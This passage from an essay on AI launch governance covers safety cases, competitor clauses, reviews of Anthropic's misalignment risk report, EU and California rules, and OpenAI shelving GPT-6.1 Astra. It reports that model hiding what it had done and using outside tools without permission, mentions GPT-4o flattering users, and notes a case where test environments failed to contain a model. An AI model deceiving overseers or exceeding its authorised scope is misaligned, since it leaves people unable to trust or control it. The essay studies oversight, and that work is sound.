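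OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that this struck him as a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another critic pointed out that persuasion can be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children, without threatening society as a whole.

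The Frontier Governance Framework covers the subject again, as "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than evaluations before release. This makes sense for a propaganda campaign, which nobody can observe until somebody runs it, but less sense for a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion, which testers can see in a transcript before release. If OpenAI looks for a harm only after release, its default is to launch without testing for that harm.

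Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities that can trigger its safeguards. A tester there might have stronger grounds for an objection, but she would still have to connect her six conversations to severe, large-scale harm.

### If a rival launches first

All three companies allow themselves to do less if their competitors do less. OpenAI's clause is the most precise. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

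These conditions put the burden of proof on whoever wants weaker safeguards. A rumour about a competitor's model, for example, would not meet them. But a rival's release can also affect an ordinary launch decision, because the advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't repeat the four conditions for that judgement. A higher chance of a defect is acceptable when the harm would happen anyway, so a careless competitor could make a launch easier to approve even if nobody at OpenAI formally used the clause.

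Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer promised to hold back regardless of its competitors. Google DeepMind says its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

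Companies don't always use this freedom. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so a delay could have been expensive.

OpenAI has since argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on a series of capability limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. That would put the burden of proof on those who want to launch at every developer, and remove much of the excuse for relaxing it. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to show to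 pass it.

### What a safety case asks of the launch side

Other safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case has a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the launch side has retrained Monday's update and now claims that the update is at most two percentage points more likely than the current model to encourage a plainly bad plan. Its evidence is 3,500 answers from each model to the same prompts. Reviewers found that the current model encouraged a bad plan in 350 answers and the update in 354. Allowing for chance, the real increase is probably no more than about 1.5 points. The launch side argues that the prompts resemble what users write and that the reviewers can recognise a harmful answer.

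Our tester reads this and notices that every prompt is a single message, while the flattery in her conversations began after about ten turns. She doesn't know how many users have long conversations about bad plans, but she doesn't need to know that to show that the argument has a gap. The launch side now has to test long conversations or limit its claim to short ones. If it limits the claim, it has no case for releasing the update to people who have long conversations.

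A written safety case lets the objector ask which line of it covers what she saw, instead of having to argue that the model was dangerous. Whoever wrote the case must explain why the evidence is enough, so anything they haven't tested counts against them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

A safety case can also mislead. Its writers usually want the launch, and a long, well-organised document can make a weak argument look strong. It also contains only the claims that somebody thought of. If nobody at the company had worried about flattery, the case for Monday's update might have covered weapons and cyberattacks in detail but left out flattery. Testers should therefore be able to add claims as well as challenge existing ones.

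OpenAI doesn't think it can write full safety cases yet. In September 2026 it called them an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

### When the risk is low but the argument is inadequate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed public attempts at such an argument. The 186-page August report covers weapons, automated research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals that the company did not intend). The misalignment part makes eight main claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely".

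Four weaker claims support that one. They draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and its tests of how well aligned they are. Each is evidence that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to show that it is very unlikely.

Whether they do depends on how independent they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of hidden misalignment is 10 percent based on experience with earlier models, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each of the other three findings is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the three are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 243, or about 0.4 percent. If one mistake produced all three, they count only once, and the chance is about 3.6 percent, nearly nine times as high. Anthropic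 itself lists some possible mistakes, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

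These judgments are consistent, just as someone can believe that a bridge will hold today's light traffic and still think the engineer's calculations are poor. Anthropic would have passed if the reviewers had been asked only whether its models were too risky, but it would have failed, at least at a high standard of proof, if it had to prove by its own argument that they were safe.

The reviewers thought the risk was low because the model's capabilities were limited, and a decision-maker could reasonably accept that reason. But it will stop applying as new models become more capable. If Anthropic's methods would have led it to report a low risk whether or not the model was dangerous, it could reach the same conclusion about a dangerous model in its next report. Accepting an inadequate argument may therefore be tolerable for one release but bad as a general policy.

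A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), was similarly mixed. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but they found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That finding is enough to trigger the response if a company treats a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule this out. Anthropic had changed its threshold for this risk since its previous risk report, so anyone judging the matter also has to compare the two versions.

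For its October review, METR relied only on the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic required no redactions, and the reviewers made only minor changes that didn't affect their conclusions. For its November review, METR also saw extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Both reviews appeared more than three months after the date they assessed, too late to affect the release of any model already in use.

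Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind only in 2025, as practice for duties it might later have under its own policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an internal review and a review by METR. An objector inside a company rarely gets published reviews like these. If a company published its staff's dissents with its safety cases, outsiders could see which gaps the staff had noticed.

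### What the law makes a developer justify

The European Union comes closest to putting the burden of proof on those who want to launch. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, with a safety margin, and must not go ahead if the risk is higher. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

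OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how one company interprets these duties. Under it, OpenAI documents why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. If it has reasonable grounds to think the justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a large change in capabilities, it reassesses the risks and updates its report. It also checks every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update.

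But the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk itself. It doesn't need the AI Office's permission to launch, whereas an American drug company has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug. Under the Code, the developer has to conclude that its model meets the level it chose, and write down its reasons so that a regulator can question them later.

The Code names four risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and expects developers to look for others. Flattery could qualify if it threatened public health on a large scale, but the objector would first have to persuade the company to call the risk systemic.

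California's law, SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it launches a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require developers to show that a model is below it. But the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises in its framework to prove safety is legally bound to do so.

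The law covers harm on a smaller scale than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The single-incident requirement matters for a case like GPT-4o, because a chatbot could contribute to many deaths in separate conversations over a year without meeting the law's definition of a catastrophe.

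SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. To be protected, they need "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to prove that the danger is real, so the standard is closer to a burden of production than to a burden of proof. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how the company is responding. A concern about flattery would rarely qualify, but a company could voluntarily apply the same standard to every concern.

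### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. During internal testing, the company's researchers raised concerns. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had scrapped the release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

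Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two main reasons. The model was more deceptive, trying to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do, using outside tools and services and taking further actions without asking for permission.

Both problems were regressions. OpenAI had found in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting safety boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The researchers who objected to 6.1 could therefore compare it with a recent model on behaviour the company already measured. Gangwar's report gives no figures, so we can't tell how much deception rose or how far the model fell short of the standard.

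It is unclear which rule OpenAI applied. The Preparedness Framework doesn't track deception as a risk, but it does call for safeguards against misalignment in models with High or Critical capabilities. To meet that requirement, the launch side can claim, among other things, that the model shows very few signs of deception or scheming. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, its test results would have undermined that claim. OpenAI could also have applied the blocking alignment evaluations described in its GPT-6 Astra system card. Under either rule, the launch side needed a good result and didn't have one.

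The concern had a very different form from the testers' unease about HH, the GPT-4o update of April 2025:

| | HH, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people had noticed | The model felt "off" and praised users too much | The model hid its actions and exceeded its instructions |
| Evidence | Hands-on impressions | Alignment tests and a comparison with earlier models |
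| Could that evidence normally block a launch? | No | Yes |
| Result | OpenAI launched it | OpenAI shelved it |

It was enough for the researchers to show that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the company allowed. Nobody seems to have asked them to prove that it would harm a particular number of users. In April 2025, according to the New York Times account of their Slack channel, the testers had also described behaviour that the company's published rules forbade, but no test scored it.

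The measurements are only one possible explanation for the different outcomes. An agent that acts without permission can delete files or send messages, and rolling back the model won't undo that, so the potential harm was greater and the standard of proof should have been higher. OpenAI had also had 17 months to learn from the GPT-4o episode, and by then it faced lawsuits and a multi-state investigation. The harm from waiting explains less. Users could turn to several other new models that OpenAI had just released, but a short delay would have done little harm with HH too.

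The events of September don't show whether OpenAI would hold a model because of a concern that nobody has measured. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed every alignment test, but two weeks before launch, three researchers who had worked with it for a week might have thought it was steering them away from certain questions, with no score to support their concern. OpenAI's 2025 promise suggests that it should at least consider a hold in that situation.

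The September decision may also have begun with such an impression. A researcher may have noticed something odd while using the model and then found it in the test results. If so, the case is a good example of finding evidence for a vague worry, but the press reports describe only the end of that process.

Nor do we know whether the hold prevented any harm, because OpenAI never released the model.

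### What changed by November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a month or two after the planned date for GPT-6.1 Astra. If the new model does what OpenAI wanted from the old one, users lost a month or two of benefit. This is one of the few holds where outsiders can roughly estimate what users lost.

The release of 6.2 doesn't by itself show that OpenAI fixed the problems in 6.1. The best evidence would be a comparison of the two models on the tests that 6.1 failed and on new tests not used to train 6.2.

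OpenAI described its current approach that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Much of the post responds to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the incident showed that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

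This monitoring could help people with a vague concern. If a tester says that a model seems evasive, an investigator could search weeks of internal use for similar behaviour before the release date, provided the company keeps the logs and lets the investigator read them. The tester would no longer have to rely only on her own 200 conversations. But monitors mainly find what people designed them to detect, so they may miss a fault that nobody has defined, just as the tests did.

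Outsiders may also hear about such concerns sooner. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for discussions with employees, settling disputes and publishing results. A tester who can't persuade her managers might be able to show her transcripts to someone who doesn't report to them. That person could make the concern public, but OpenAI would still decide whether to launch.
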